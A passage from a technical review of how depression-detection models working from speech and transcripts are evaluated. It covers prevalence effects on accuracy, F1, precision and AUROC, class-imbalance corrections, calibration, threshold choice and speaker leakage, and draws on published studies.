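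Recall is calculated only from people who are depressed and specificity only from people who are not, so neither depends on the proportion of depressed people in the test group. The same is true of any measure calculated from these two alone. The measures marked "yes" combine counts from both groups, so their values change with that proportion.

A weaker model from the same experiment shows that accuracy and F1 can also understate a model's ability. Using the transcripts without the language model's estimate, the network had an accuracy of 67%, below the 69% for calling nobody depressed. Yet it found 43 of the 86 depressed participants and correctly classified 141 of the other 189 as not depressed. This gives a J of 0.25, compared with 0 for calling everybody or nobody depressed. Its F1 was 0.49, barely above the 0.48 for calling everybody depressed.

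### The same error rates where depression is rarer

About 31% of the people in E-DAIC are depressed, compared with 10% in the screening studies that Negeri and colleagues pooled. If the model screened 1,000 people at that lower prevalence with the same recall and specificity, it would detect 63 of the 100 depressed people and miss 37. Among the other 900, it would correctly clear 738 and wrongly flag 162. Of the 225 people flagged, only 63, or 28%, would be depressed.

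The general formulas need only the sensitivity (Se), the specificity (Sp) and the prevalence (p):

Accuracy = Se × p + Sp × (1 − p)

Precision = Se × p / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

F1 = 2 × Se × p / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) + p)

The formula for precision appears in *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021), which warns against carrying precision from one population to another without this correction. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) derives an equivalent formula for F1. Applied to the E-DAIC model, they give:

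| Prevalence | Accuracy | Accuracy of calling nobody depressed | Precision | F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 50% | 78% | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 31% (E-DAIC) | 76% | 69% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 80% | 90% | 28% | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 81% | 95% | 16% | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Accuracy rises as depression becomes rarer, because the model classifies people without depression more accurately than people with it, and they make up more of the sample. At 10% prevalence, accuracy reaches 80%, ten points below the 90% achieved by labelling nobody depressed. Precision falls because there are fewer depressed people to detect and more false alarms. Recall, specificity, balanced accuracy and J are the same in every row.

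The projection assumes that the error rates stay the same, but they could be higher or lower in a different group of people. For example, if the depressed people in a clinic have milder symptoms than those in E-DAIC, recall will probably be lower too.

Most published precision figures come from groups in which depression is far more common than it would be in a screening programme. Maran, Braquehais and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression*, pooled 105 studies of speech. In the 57 studies that reported the share of participants with depression, it averaged 46% and was never below 21%. Using the best result from each study, they calculated a pooled sensitivity of 0.84, specificity of 0.83 and precision of 0.81.

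At 46% prevalence, the pooled sensitivity of 0.84 and specificity of 0.83 imply a precision of 0.81, consistent with the pooled precision. At 10% prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity imply a precision of 0.35. With the worst result from each study (sensitivity 0.63, specificity 0.60), precision at 10% prevalence would be 0.15. Readers often can't make this correction for a single study because only 47 of the 105 studies reported specificity, while 86 reported accuracy.

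### Why F1 scores from different datasets are not comparable

Labelling everyone as depressed gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the proportion of people who are depressed. This baseline rises with prevalence and is 0.46 on DAIC-WOZ, 0.70 on ANDROIDS and 0.73 on D-Vlog. Gimeno-Gómez and colleagues obtained an F1 of 0.78 on D-Vlog, which is only slightly above the baseline if their test videos had the same proportion labelled depressed as the whole dataset. Their F1 of 0.67 on DAIC-WOZ is well above the baseline of 0.46.

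If the E-DAIC model kept the same recall and specificity in a group with D-Vlog's share of depressed cases, its F1 would rise from 0.62 to 0.71. That is still lower than the F1 from calling everyone in that group depressed.

The ranking of two systems by F1 can also reverse as prevalence changes, so correcting for a constant would not solve this. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) shows this reversal with hypothetical classifiers, and it also happens with the E-DAIC results. The language model's rating alone had a recall of 67% and a specificity of 73%, which gives an F1 of 0.59 at E-DAIC's prevalence, compared with 0.62 for the combined model. Above a prevalence of about 51%, the rating alone has the higher F1. At D-Vlog's prevalence, its F1 would be 0.72, compared with 0.71 for the combined model. The proportion of depressed participants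 in the test set could therefore change which system a research group concludes is better. Brabec and colleagues recommend plotting F1 across a range of prevalences instead of reporting one value.

"F1" can refer to several different numbers, even on one dataset. The combined E-DAIC model has an F1 of 0.62 for the depressed group, 0.82 for the non-depressed group, 0.72 as a macro average and 0.76 as an average weighted by group size. A paper that reports only "F1 = 0.76" may therefore describe the same predictions as one that reports 0.62. *Dep-LLM* (2026) reports all four kinds for DAIC-WOZ, so readers can check whether a model with a good overall score is poor at detecting depression.

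Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, examined 32 measures and advised against using F1 in medicine. They argue that a measure's expected value should be best when the model gives the correct probabilities, so that an incorrect model can't score better than a correct one. They also argue that a measure should either describe statistical performance alone or weigh errors by their consequences. F1 was the only one of the 32 that failed both criteria. Leaving out true negatives implies a judgement about which outcomes matter, but nobody has derived that judgement from what happens to patients.

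Macro-F1, usually the main figure reported in this field, also takes true negatives into account. It still depends on prevalence, as the table shows, where it falls from 0.72 to 0.57. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper about language models that grade other systems' output, points out that when one group is rare, a few errors in the larger group can change macro-F1 sharply. It recommends balanced accuracy or J instead.

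J also implicitly weights the two kinds of error. In E-DAIC, each missed case lowers J by 1/86 and each false alarm lowers it by 1/189, so one missed case counts as much as 2.2 false alarms. At 10% prevalence, it counts as much as nine. These ratios depend on the proportion of depressed people in the group, not on the harm each error does. J is useful for checking whether a system detects anything and for comparing results across datasets with different proportions of depressed people, but it does not show whether a system is worth using or where its threshold should be.

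### Why AUROC can look good while precision is poor

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give formulas relating AUROC to AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates. If the threshold is set at each depressed person's score in turn, AUROC is the mean specificity across those thresholds and AUPRC is the mean precision.

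Specificity does not depend on how many people are depressed, so neither does AUROC. In a group of 950 people without depression and 50 with it, even a specificity of 90% means 95 false alarms, more than the number of depressed people. *Metrics reloaded* gives a simulated example with a rare condition in which the AUROC is 0.95 but the average precision is 0.32.

The language model's rating of the E-DAIC transcripts is a less extreme case. Its AUROC is 0.825, and 53% of the people it flags are depressed. If prevalence were 10% and the error rates stayed the same, the AUROC would still be 0.825, but only 22% of the flagged people would be depressed.

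Researchers disagree about whether AUROC is suitable when few people are depressed. Brabec and colleagues consider it usually inappropriate under heavy imbalance, because much of the area can come from thresholds that produce too many false alarms to be usable. Van Calster and colleagues argue that it isn't misleading, because it is meant to measure only how well the scores separate the two groups. They add that even a very high AUROC isn't enough to show that a model is useful. Dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but the model would then label nobody depressed at a threshold of 0.5.

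McDermott and colleagues also dispute the common belief that AUPRC is the better measure whenever one class is rare. AUPRC differs in giving extra weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. This may suit a service that can see only the few people with the highest scores, but not one mainly concerned with missed cases, since these have lower scores.

The extra weight can also favour groups in which the condition is more common. In one simulation, McDermott and colleagues mixed two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly adjusted the scores to improve the overall AUPRC. The ranking improved in the 5% group and, in the more realistic version of the experiment, got worse in the 1% group. On real datasets the effect was clear only where the groups' prevalences differed considerably. Maran and colleagues report that depression is more common among the women in DAIC-WOZ than among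 the men. Developers who select models by average precision should therefore check the results for men separately.

AUROC and the threshold-based measures can also rank two systems differently. The language model's rating alone has higher AUROC and average precision (0.67 against 0.59) than the combined E-DAIC model, but lower macro-F1 (0.69 against 0.72) and J (0.40 against 0.45). The testing method may be part of the reason. The ratings all came from one fixed language model, while each participant's score from the combined model came from a separately trained network. Scores from 275 networks may not share a scale, which would distort the ranking of participants.

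A good AUROC therefore justifies further work on a system. Someone deciding whether to act on a positive result learns more from precision at the planned threshold and expected prevalence than from either summary score.

### Published results recomputed

In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues recalculated the results of 25 speech studies as J. They took the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity from *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning using speech samples in depression*, a review by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024).

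The clearest case is Chlasta, Wołk and Krejtz (2019), *Automated speech-based screening of depression using deep convolutional neural networks*. They converted 15-second clips from DAIC-WOZ into spectrograms and classified them with image-recognition networks. The review lists their accuracy as 78%, with a sensitivity of 0.14 and a specificity of 1.0, which gives a J of 0.14. Those figures are consistent with a test set of 27 people in which the system identified one of the seven who were depressed and correctly classified the other 20 as not depressed. Classifying all 27 as not depressed would have given an accuracy of 74%.

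Several of the networks that Chlasta and colleagues tried had this same accuracy, each on its own random test set of 27 people. The counts behind it, worked out here from the published percentages, could hardly differ more:

| Network | Depressed people found | False alarms | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 21 | 78% | 0.00 |
| ResNet-34, averaging several predictions | 1 of 7 | 0 of 20 | 78% | 0.14 |
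| ResNet-50, larger images | 4 of 7 | 3 of 20 | 78% | 0.42 |
| ResNet-101, largest images | 2 of 2 | 6 of 25 | 78% | 0.76 |

The first network did exactly what the trivial program does. The last has an impressive J, but it rests on two depressed people.

Across the 25 studies, J ranges from −0.06 to 0.95. The median, 0.66, is close to the J of 0.70 that the PHQ-9 reaches against a semistructured interview. Accuracy and J sometimes rank studies differently. Othmani and colleagues had a higher accuracy than Saidi and colleagues (73% versus 68%) but a lower J (0.30 versus 0.36). Recalculating the scores as J shows that a few models performed at about chance level, but most still look strong. The more serious reason to doubt the high scores is that, by Sha and colleagues' count, 12 of the 25 studies had or risked overlap between training and test data.

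The recalculated table also allows a check that any reader can make. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by prevalence, so the three figures together reveal the prevalence:

p = (accuracy − specificity) / (sensitivity − specificity)

For Othmani and colleagues this gives 29%, the expected figure for DAIC-WOZ. For two other DAIC-WOZ studies in the table, by Bhavya and colleagues and by Marriwala and colleagues, it gives 69% and 71%. Most likely, the labels were swapped somewhere between the experiment and the table, so that "positive" meant "not depressed", although a resampled test set could have the same effect. If the labels were swapped, the sensitivity for depression was 0.50 and 0.42, rather than 0.79 and 0.63. J is the same either way, which makes it useful when papers don't say which group they treated as positive.

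### A test with 13% depressed

Sha and colleagues also ran their own experiment on Bridge2AI, a dataset of 833 people from five specialty clinics in North America. The clinics recruited people with known conditions, including voice, neurological and mood disorders. About 13% of those with a PHQ-9 score reached the cutoff of 10. (The paper's counts of 100 and 678 do not add up to its stated total of 773, so the percentages are the safer figures.)

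The researchers chose eleven measurements that had looked promising in earlier work, such as variation in pitch, speaking rate and the small irregularities between vocal fold vibrations known as jitter. None correlated with depression more strongly than 0.08 in either direction. They gave all eleven to three standard classifiers and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the speakers into training and test sets. They trained a fourth model, a recurrent neural network, on mel-frequency cepstral coefficients over time, using 20 random splits.

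| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | J (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 78% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.01 (0.06) |
| Recurrent network | 77% | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.00 (0.08) |
| Support vector machine | 66% | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.02 (0.10) |
| Logistic regression | 57% | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.08 (0.10) |

The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had the highest accuracy, but this was still nine points below the 87% for calling nobody depressed. It flagged 14% of the depressed people and 12% of the others, about the same as picking people at random. Logistic regression had the lowest accuracy and the highest J, but its J of 0.08 was also small compared with how much it varied between divisions.

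This is good evidence that a few standard voice measurements, taken from a short reading, do not reveal depression in a mixed group of patients, but much weaker evidence about voice in general. The raw recordings were unavailable, so the researchers could not test learned embeddings. They did not tune their models, and each training set contained only around 80 depressed people. Many participants also had disorders that affect speech directly, which could hide a modest effect of depression.

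The speaking task also affects the results. Participants read a passage about rainbows or retold a story, and the published figures come from the reading. No recordings of free speech were available. *Speech-based Clinical Depression Screening* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that reading gave worse results than psychiatric interviews or conversations with a chatbot, and that learned features did substantially better than traditional acoustic ones. The Kintsugi model also scored lowest on the read passage when Wiley and colleagues tested it on pregnant women.

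In contrast to the null result from Bridge2AI, *Robust Speech and Natural Language Processing Models for Depression Screening* (Lu, Harati and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of at least 0.80 for an acoustic model using conversational speech. The dataset covers 11,000 users, and no speaker appears in both the training and test data. The researchers work for Ellipsis Health, which developed the model, so the finding needs independent confirmation. The difference between the two results could come from the task, the features, the amount of data or the participants.

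J also describes performance at only one threshold. A classifier with a badly placed threshold can flag almost nobody and have a J near zero even if its scores rank people fairly well. Sha and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would have shown whether the random forest's scores contained any information. But the other models flagged many more people and still had a low J, so a large effect hidden by the threshold is unlikely.

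### The minimum to report

A reader who has the four counts can calculate every threshold-based measure in this section, so a paper should always print them, with one decision per person and not per clip. It should also state the threshold and how the researchers chose it. For the E-DAIC model, a minimal report would look like this, with approximate intervals calculated from the published results:

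| Figure | Value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People tested, and how many were depressed | 275, of whom 86 (31%) | |
| TP, FP, FN, TN | 54, 34, 32, 155 | |
| Sensitivity | 63% | 52% to 72% |
| Specificity | 82% | 76% to 87% |
| Youden's J | 0.45 | 0.33 to 0.56 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.70 to 0.83 |
| Precision in the test group | 61% | 51% to 71% |
| Precision at the intended prevalence (here 10%) | 28% | 22% to 35% |

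Papers can also report accuracy and F1 for comparison with older work, provided that they show the scores of the two trivial programs alongside. For any model meant for medical use, Van Calster and colleagues recommend adding three things: a calibration plot, a plot of the scores for each group, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit. The calibration plot shows whether, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are depressed. Net benefit weighs false positives against true positives by their consequences.

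The confidence intervals are wide even with 275 people, and many studies test far fewer. A system that finds 8 of the 12 depressed people in the DAIC-WOZ development set has a sensitivity of 67%, with an interval from about 39% to 86%. Finding one more of them would raise the sensitivity to 75%.

Repeating the training does not remove this uncertainty. *ParaCalib* (2026) reports macro-F1, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC on DAIC-WOZ as averages, with standard deviations, over five random seeds (the starting values for the random steps in training). That is better than reporting a single run, which might be lucky. But all five runs use the same test participants, so the standard deviation measures how much the results vary with training, not how much they would vary with other people.

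Researchers also should not discard participants to make a test set match the prevalence they expect in practice. Brabec and colleagues show that this loses information, since the formula for precision already adjusts for prevalence. Reducing the prevalence in E-DAIC to 10% while keeping everyone without depression would leave only 21 of the 86 depressed participants. The margin of error for sensitivity would double, from about 10 percentage points to 20. At low prevalence, the uncertainty in precision depends mostly on the number of false alarms. The 34 false alarms in E-DAIC account for over three quarters of the uncertainty in the projected precision of 28%, and testing more people without depression would reduce that uncertainty.

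## Training on few depressed speakers and setting the threshold

A classifier learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far its scores are from the labels. The usual loss, cross-entropy, averages −log(p) over the training examples, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. Suppose 13 of 100 training speakers are depressed, the same share as in Bridge2AI. A model that gives everyone a 0.5 probability of depression has a loss of 0.69, and 87% of it comes from the people without depression. Lowering that probability to 0.13 for everyone cuts the loss to 0.39, so the model can reduce its loss by learning how rare depression is without learning anything about voices.

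If 13% of the training speakers are depressed, a recording must be at least 6.7 times as typical of depressed speakers as of the others (87/13) to score above 0.5. Few vocal cues are that strong, so a model with weak evidence labels nearly everyone "not depressed". Its scores may still be correct, and then lowering the threshold is enough. If the recordings contain no usable signal, neither a new threshold nor a rebalanced training set will help.

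A model can also easily memorize the depressed speakers when there are few of them. Sha and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained a recurrent network to detect loneliness using a dataset with only 56 lonely people. After ten passes through the training data, Youden's J was 0.79 for the training speakers and −0.11 for new ones.

### Changing the loss

A weighted loss counts each mistake on a depressed example more heavily. *Disentangling Depression from Cognitive Decline in Elderly Speech Using Concurrent Clinical Assessments* (2026) describes a classifier trained on 209 observations of 89 older people, with 41 of the observations labelled depressed. The weights were inversely proportional to class size, so a depressed observation counted 4.1 times as much as a non-depressed one. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Depression Detection from Speech* (2025)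 instead uses a weighted sampler, which has much the same effect because it draws examples from the rarer class more often.

There is little evidence that weighting helps a model distinguish depressed people from those who are not depressed. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested weighting on five public datasets unrelated to depression. The average AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.861, and the average F1 rose from 0.530 to 0.533.

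Focal loss reduces the influence of examples that the model already classifies well. It multiplies each example's cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the labeled class and γ is usually about 2. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss and one with p = 0.4 keeps 36%. Most of the easy examples are people without depression, so they no longer dominate the training loss. But the hard examples also include people with the wrong label, and there are probably many of them when the label comes from a questionnaire.

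*HiPAD* (Chlasta and Struzik, 2026) used focal loss with γ = 2 on two age groups of 87 and 88 training participants, of whom only 11 and 10 reached the PHQ-9 cutoff. With gait measurements and an interview transcript as input, the model classified everyone in both groups as not depressed. Adding a short description of each person's personality and circumstances raised agreement with the PHQ-9 label from a kappa of 0 to about 0.65. The loss was the same both times, so the main obstacle was uninformative input rather than class imbalance.

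Focal loss also changes how scores relate to the probability of depression. With γ = 2, the score that minimizes the loss is about 0.37 for a group in which 20% are depressed, and 0.5 for a group in which half are. Without class weights, focal loss therefore pulls an ideal model's scores towards 0.5 but doesn't move anyone across the default threshold.

### Changing the training set

Random undersampling discards people without depression until the two groups are equal. In E-DAIC it would remove 103 of 189 people, and in the older *HiPAD* group it would leave 22 people in total. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) simulated datasets of 2,500 people in which 1% had the condition. Undersampling left about 50 people in each, too few to reliably fit an ordinary logistic regression with 24 predictors.

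Random oversampling keeps everyone and duplicates depressed examples. It adds no information, and a flexible model can memorize the copies. SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) creates new examples instead. It takes a depressed person's measurements x, picks one of the five most similar depressed people, with measurements y, and places a new example at a random point between them:

New example = x + λ(y − x), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

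If x has an average pitch of 110 hertz and y has one of 210, then λ = 0.5 gives a synthetic speaker at 160 hertz, who may resemble neither. Neighbours are usually more alike than this, but with only 11 depressed people, each person's five nearest neighbours are half of the other ten, so some may not be very similar.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) tested SMOTE on a collection of public datasets. SMOTE did better than training without resampling in 83.5% of comparisons by G-mean (the square root of sensitivity times specificity), but in only 49.7% by AUROC. With two strong classifiers, lowering the threshold without resampling gave a G-mean about 0.04 higher than SMOTE did. SMOTE therefore mostly changed how many cases the classifier flagged rather than how well it ranked them.

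An earlier benchmark by Kovács, which they also review, is more favourable to SMOTE. Over 104 datasets, SMOTE raised the average AUROC of a support vector machine from 0.857 to 0.900 and that of a decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881. Kovács didn't test stronger classifiers, class weights or a tuned threshold. Depression studies often use support vector machines, so SMOTE could still help some of these studies. It is less promising for learned embeddings with thousands of numbers per clip, because theory and experiments suggest it works poorly with so many features.

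Resampling before splitting the data invalidates the test. If a recording appears twice and a random fifth of the data becomes the test set, a copy in the test set has about an 80% chance of having its duplicate in the training set. SMOTE causes a similar problem when used before the split, because it builds training examples partly from test participants' data. Intharah and colleagues estimate from a random sample of published applications that 37% resample the whole dataset before splitting it. They also cite a review of more than 20 studies predicting preterm birth, whose near-perfect scores fell sharply when the reviewers split the data before oversampling.

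Developers should leave the test set unbalanced too, because balancing it would raise precision without improving the model.

### More segments and synthetic speech

Audio researchers often cut each recording into pieces. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026) uses three-second chunks that overlap by half, so six minutes of speech yields 239 chunks, each with the speaker's label. *When LLMs Meets Acoustic Landmarks* (2024) describes sub-dialogue shuffling, which selects stretches of an interview with random start and end points. Researchers can balance the classes by taking more stretches from depressed participants. *It Hears, It Sees too* (2025) extends the method to video by keeping the transcript, sound and images aligned.

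Cutting recordings into chunks gives a network more varied input, but it doesn't add people. According to a standard formula from survey statistics, m chunks from the same person are worth roughly m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between those chunks. The 239 chunks are worth about two independent ones at r = 0.5, and fewer than ten even at r = 0.1. Talkative participants also produce more chunks, so developers should set class weights to give each person equal influence.

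Researchers must divide recordings into training and test data before cutting them into chunks, or at least keep all of a person's chunks in the same set. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning in Depression Severity*, checked 66 papers on DAIC-WOZ. At least six had split the data after cutting, so the same person could appear in both sets, and another 16 gave too little detail to tell.

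Some groups generate new interviews or speech. *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026) adds whole interviews that a language model wrote for invented people with specified symptoms. A classifier trained on these may learn the language model's portrayal of how depressed people talk. *DepFlow* (2026) generates speech from the DAIC-WOZ training set and uses it only for training. However, the researchers had also fine-tuned the speech generator on the development recordings, so the test set gives a more reliable estimate of performance than the development set.

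### What rebalancing does to probabilities

A model is calibrated if each score equals the share of people with that score who are depressed. For example, 30% of the people who score 0.30 are depressed. The table shows an invented group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom are depressed. The first column lists the scores from a calibrated model.

| Calibrated score | People | Depressed | Score after balanced training |
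|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 0.08 | 250 | 20 | 0.44 |
| 0.15 | 120 | 18 | 0.61 |
| 0.30 | 80 | 24 | 0.79 |
| 0.56 | 50 | 28 | 0.92 |

The last column shows what would happen if the developer balanced the classes by weighting, undersampling or duplication and the model otherwise learned the same thing. Balancing changes the ratio of depressed to other people from 1:9 to 1:1, which multiplies the odds of every score p, p / (1 − p), by nine. The new scores imply about 370 depressed people instead of 100. They rank everyone in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. A threshold of 0.5 on the new scores flags the same 250 people as a threshold of 0.10 on the old ones.

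Results on real data are similar. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues predicted cancer in women with ovarian tumours. In the training set, 518 of 2,695 women had cancer. Balancing the classes should have multiplied the predicted odds of cancer by 4.2, and the resampled models overestimated the odds by a factor of 3.7 to 4.5. The AUROC stayed at 0.79 to 0.80. At the default threshold, the original logistic regression detected 31% of the cancers and correctly classified 96% of the women without cancer. Either resampling or lowering the threshold to 0.192 brought sensitivity to around 70% and specificity to around 75%.

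*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) extended this to more complex models and ten clinical datasets with over 600,000 patients. No resampling method consistently improved the AUROC, and calibration usually got worse. The damage, measured partly with the Brier score (the average squared difference between score and outcome), depended on the imbalance. In a diabetes dataset with 35% positive cases, oversampling raised a logistic regression's Brier score only from 0.158 to 0.166. In another dataset with 4% positive, it raised a boosted-tree model's Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162. DAIC-WOZ, with 30% positive, is closer to the first dataset. None of the ten datasets concerned depression, and the researchers caution that very small datasets may behave differently.

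Liu is less critical of SMOTE, which increased the average gap between scores and observed rates only from 0.052 to 0.061 and raised AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867. Undersampling increased the gap to 0.186. Recalibrating the SMOTE model reduced the gap to 0.021, but AUROC fell to 0.848, slightly below that of the original model. The recalibrated model gave more accurate probabilities than the original but was no better at telling people apart. Liu did not recalibrate a model trained on the original data, which might have achieved the same result with less work.

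### Correcting for a different prevalence

Even a calibrated model will give the wrong probabilities where depression is rarer or more common than in its training data. The correction is:

New odds = old odds × (odds of the new prevalence ÷ odds of the training prevalence)

E-DAIC has 86 depressed people and 189 others, so the odds of depression are 0.455. In a clinic with 10% prevalence, the odds are 0.111, so the correction multiplies the odds of every score by 0.111/0.455, or 0.244. A score of 0.50 becomes 0.20, and a score of 0.80 becomes 0.49. For a model trained on balanced data, the training prevalence in the formula is 50%, and the 0.79 in the table above goes back to 0.30.

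The formula assumes that people with and without depression in the clinic sound like their counterparts in the training data, and that only the proportion who are depressed differs. It will be wrong if the clinic's cases are milder. It also fails after SMOTE, as Liu found, because SMOTE changes what the depressed examples look like as well as their number.

The alternative is to recalibrate on people who were not in the training data and among whom depression is as common as in the intended setting. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used the simplest method, which adds the same constant to everyone's predicted log-odds. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from scores to outcomes, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function. With only a few dozen depressed people, the single constant is the safest choice because a more flexible curve could fit chance patterns. Intharah and colleagues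 cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration could not always undo the damage from resampling.

### Choosing the threshold

Different rules can lead to very different systems even when the scores are the same. For the 1,000 people above, flagging everyone at or above the threshold gives:

| Rule | Threshold | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
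| Default | 0.50 | 50 | 28% | 98% | 56% | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Maximum F1 | 0.30 | 130 | 52% | 91% | 40% | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Maximum J | 0.15 | 250 | 70% | 80% | 28% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity of at least 80% | 0.08 | 500 | 90% | 54% | 18% | 0.30 | 0.44 |

The default threshold of 0.5 makes the fewest total errors if the scores are calibrated, but it gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight. The threshold with the highest F1 changes with prevalence, so it may not suit a new clinic. Youden's J is highest when the system flags everyone whose calibrated score exceeds the prevalence, here 10%. Training on balanced classes and using a threshold of 0.5 applies the same rule, so a developer who does this has chosen to maximize J, perhaps without realizing it.

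A minimum sensitivity is easier to explain to a clinic, but hard to guarantee with small samples. A threshold that finds 10 of the 12 depressed people in the DAIC-WOZ development set meets an 80% target, but its true sensitivity could be as low as 55%. With calibrated scores, the developer can instead derive the threshold from the number of false alarms that are acceptable for each case found. That number is a judgement about harm and cannot be estimated from the data.

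Whatever rule the developer uses to set the threshold, they must apply it without looking at the test labels. Ishikawa and Duke did this for the language model's rating of the E-DAIC transcripts. For each participant, they chose the threshold that gave the highest macro-F1 on the other 274 participants and then classified the one left out. The thresholds were all close to 0.15, but any two of these groups of 274 share 273 people, so a new sample could still have a noticeably different best threshold.

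The low threshold also suggests that the model's ratings understate the risk, so a rating of 0.15 should not be read as a 15% chance of depression. Of the 166 people the rule left unflagged, 28 (17%) were depressed. If the ratings were calibrated, that share should have been well below 15%, because the highest rating in the unflagged group was roughly 0.15.

A threshold chosen for one model also does not carry over to another. Chlasta and Struzik predicted PHQ-9 totals with two language models. On validation data, one model's predictions ranged from 2.0 to 5.0 and the other's from 0.67 to 9.78. Almost everyone would fall below a threshold of 5 with the first model, but not with the second.

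### Tools that may answer "indeterminate"

Some tools use two thresholds. They flag people above the upper one, clear people below the lower one, and call everyone in between indeterminate. Kintsugi's documentation for its released voice model, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, includes code for choosing both thresholds. The user sets a limit on the share of indeterminate results (20% or 35% in the examples), and the code can then find the thresholds that give the highest specificity while keeping sensitivity at or above 80%. It excludes indeterminate results from both measures.

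Suppose that such a tool screens 100 depressed people. It finds 30 indeterminate and flags 56 of the other 70. The reported sensitivity is 56/70, or 80%, but the tool flagged only 56 of the 100 depressed people. Now add 900 people without depression, of whom 270 are indeterminate and 504 of the other 630 are cleared. Specificity is also 80% by the same method. What the clinic gets depends on what it does with the 300 indeterminate people:

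| Treatment of indeterminate results | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 80% | 80% | 0.60 |
| No further action, as if cleared | 56% | 86% | 0.42 |
| Follow-up for all, as if flagged | 86% | 56% | 0.42 |

Withholding a verdict on uncertain cases can make sense if, for example, those people then fill in a PHQ-9. The sensitivity and specificity of the whole procedure then also depend on the PHQ-9, and the clinic has to plan for 300 extra questionnaires per 1,000 people.

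The Kintsugi code also calculates an AUROC that leaves out up to 20% of cases as indeterminate. This figure isn't comparable with an ordinary AUROC, because excluding the people who are hardest to classify raises it. A fair comparison requires the numbers of people flagged, cleared and left indeterminate, counted separately for those with and without depression.

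## Building a test that measures depression and not the speaker or the interview

A system can get good scores at a sensible threshold by responding to something other than depression. In recorded interviews, the depression label is correlated with individual speakers' voices and with the questions the interviewer chose to ask. A model that learns either correlation will score well on any test that contains it, but will probably do much worse on a new patient in a clinic.

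### Recognising the speaker

Each participant in DAIC-WOZ gave one interview and has one label. When researchers cut the interview into segments, they get dozens of clips with the same voice and the same label. If some of these clips are in the training set and others in the test set, a model can predict the label by recognising the voice, which is called speaker leakage.

Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how much a score can rise when the same speakers appear in both the training and test data. They cut the speech of all 189 participants into 6,545 segments and set aside 38 people, whose segments they divided into two halves of 714. One half served as the test set throughout. The first training set had 5,117 segments, all from the other 151 people. The second was the same size but included the other 714 segments from the 38 test speakers,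 so only the overlap in speakers differed.

Most of the models build on Wav2Vec 2.0, a neural network that has learned general patterns of speech from unlabelled recordings. Fine-tuning also adjusts that network's weights for the depression task. The last column shows how often a classifier could tell which of the 38 people was speaking. Guessing would be right 2.6% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy on new speakers | Accuracy with speaker overlap | Speaker identified (with overlap) |
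|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec, frozen | 54.06% | 76.75% | 95.94% |
| Wav2Vec, fine-tuned | 58.74% | 97.65% | 90.95% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 62.36% | 94.78% | 67.25% |
| Wav2Vec using all layers, fine-tuned | 70.31% | 98.31% | 94.96% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 66.57% | 96.49% | 88.66% |
| XLS-R (a multilingual relative) plus standard voice measurements, fine-tuned | 58.68% | 66.99% | 4.62% |

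The second row shows the largest drop, from 97.65% to 58.74%. On new speakers, the fine-tuned model was only four points more accurate than a program that gives every segment the same label. The figure for such a program comes from another version of the XLS-R model, which had an accuracy of 54.76% with both training sets and an F1 of 0.708. Giving all 714 segments the same label produces exactly these results if 391 of them have that label. (The paper lists the 0.708 as a macro-F1, but the program's macro-F1 would be 0.35.)

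Adversarial training is meant to stop the network from learning who is speaking. A second classifier is trained to identify the speaker from the network's internal activations, while the network is trained to make that classifier fail. This reduced speaker identification accuracy from 91% to 67%, still far above chance. Depression detection accuracy on new speakers rose by less than four points, and in the model using all layers it fell by almost the same amount.

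The XLS-R model could barely identify speakers and gained the least from overlap, which fits the explanation that the other models recognised voices. This is weak support, because a model that had learned little overall would show the same pattern. The comparison between the two training sets is stronger evidence. It used a single random choice of 38 test speakers, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but a second research group found a similar result.

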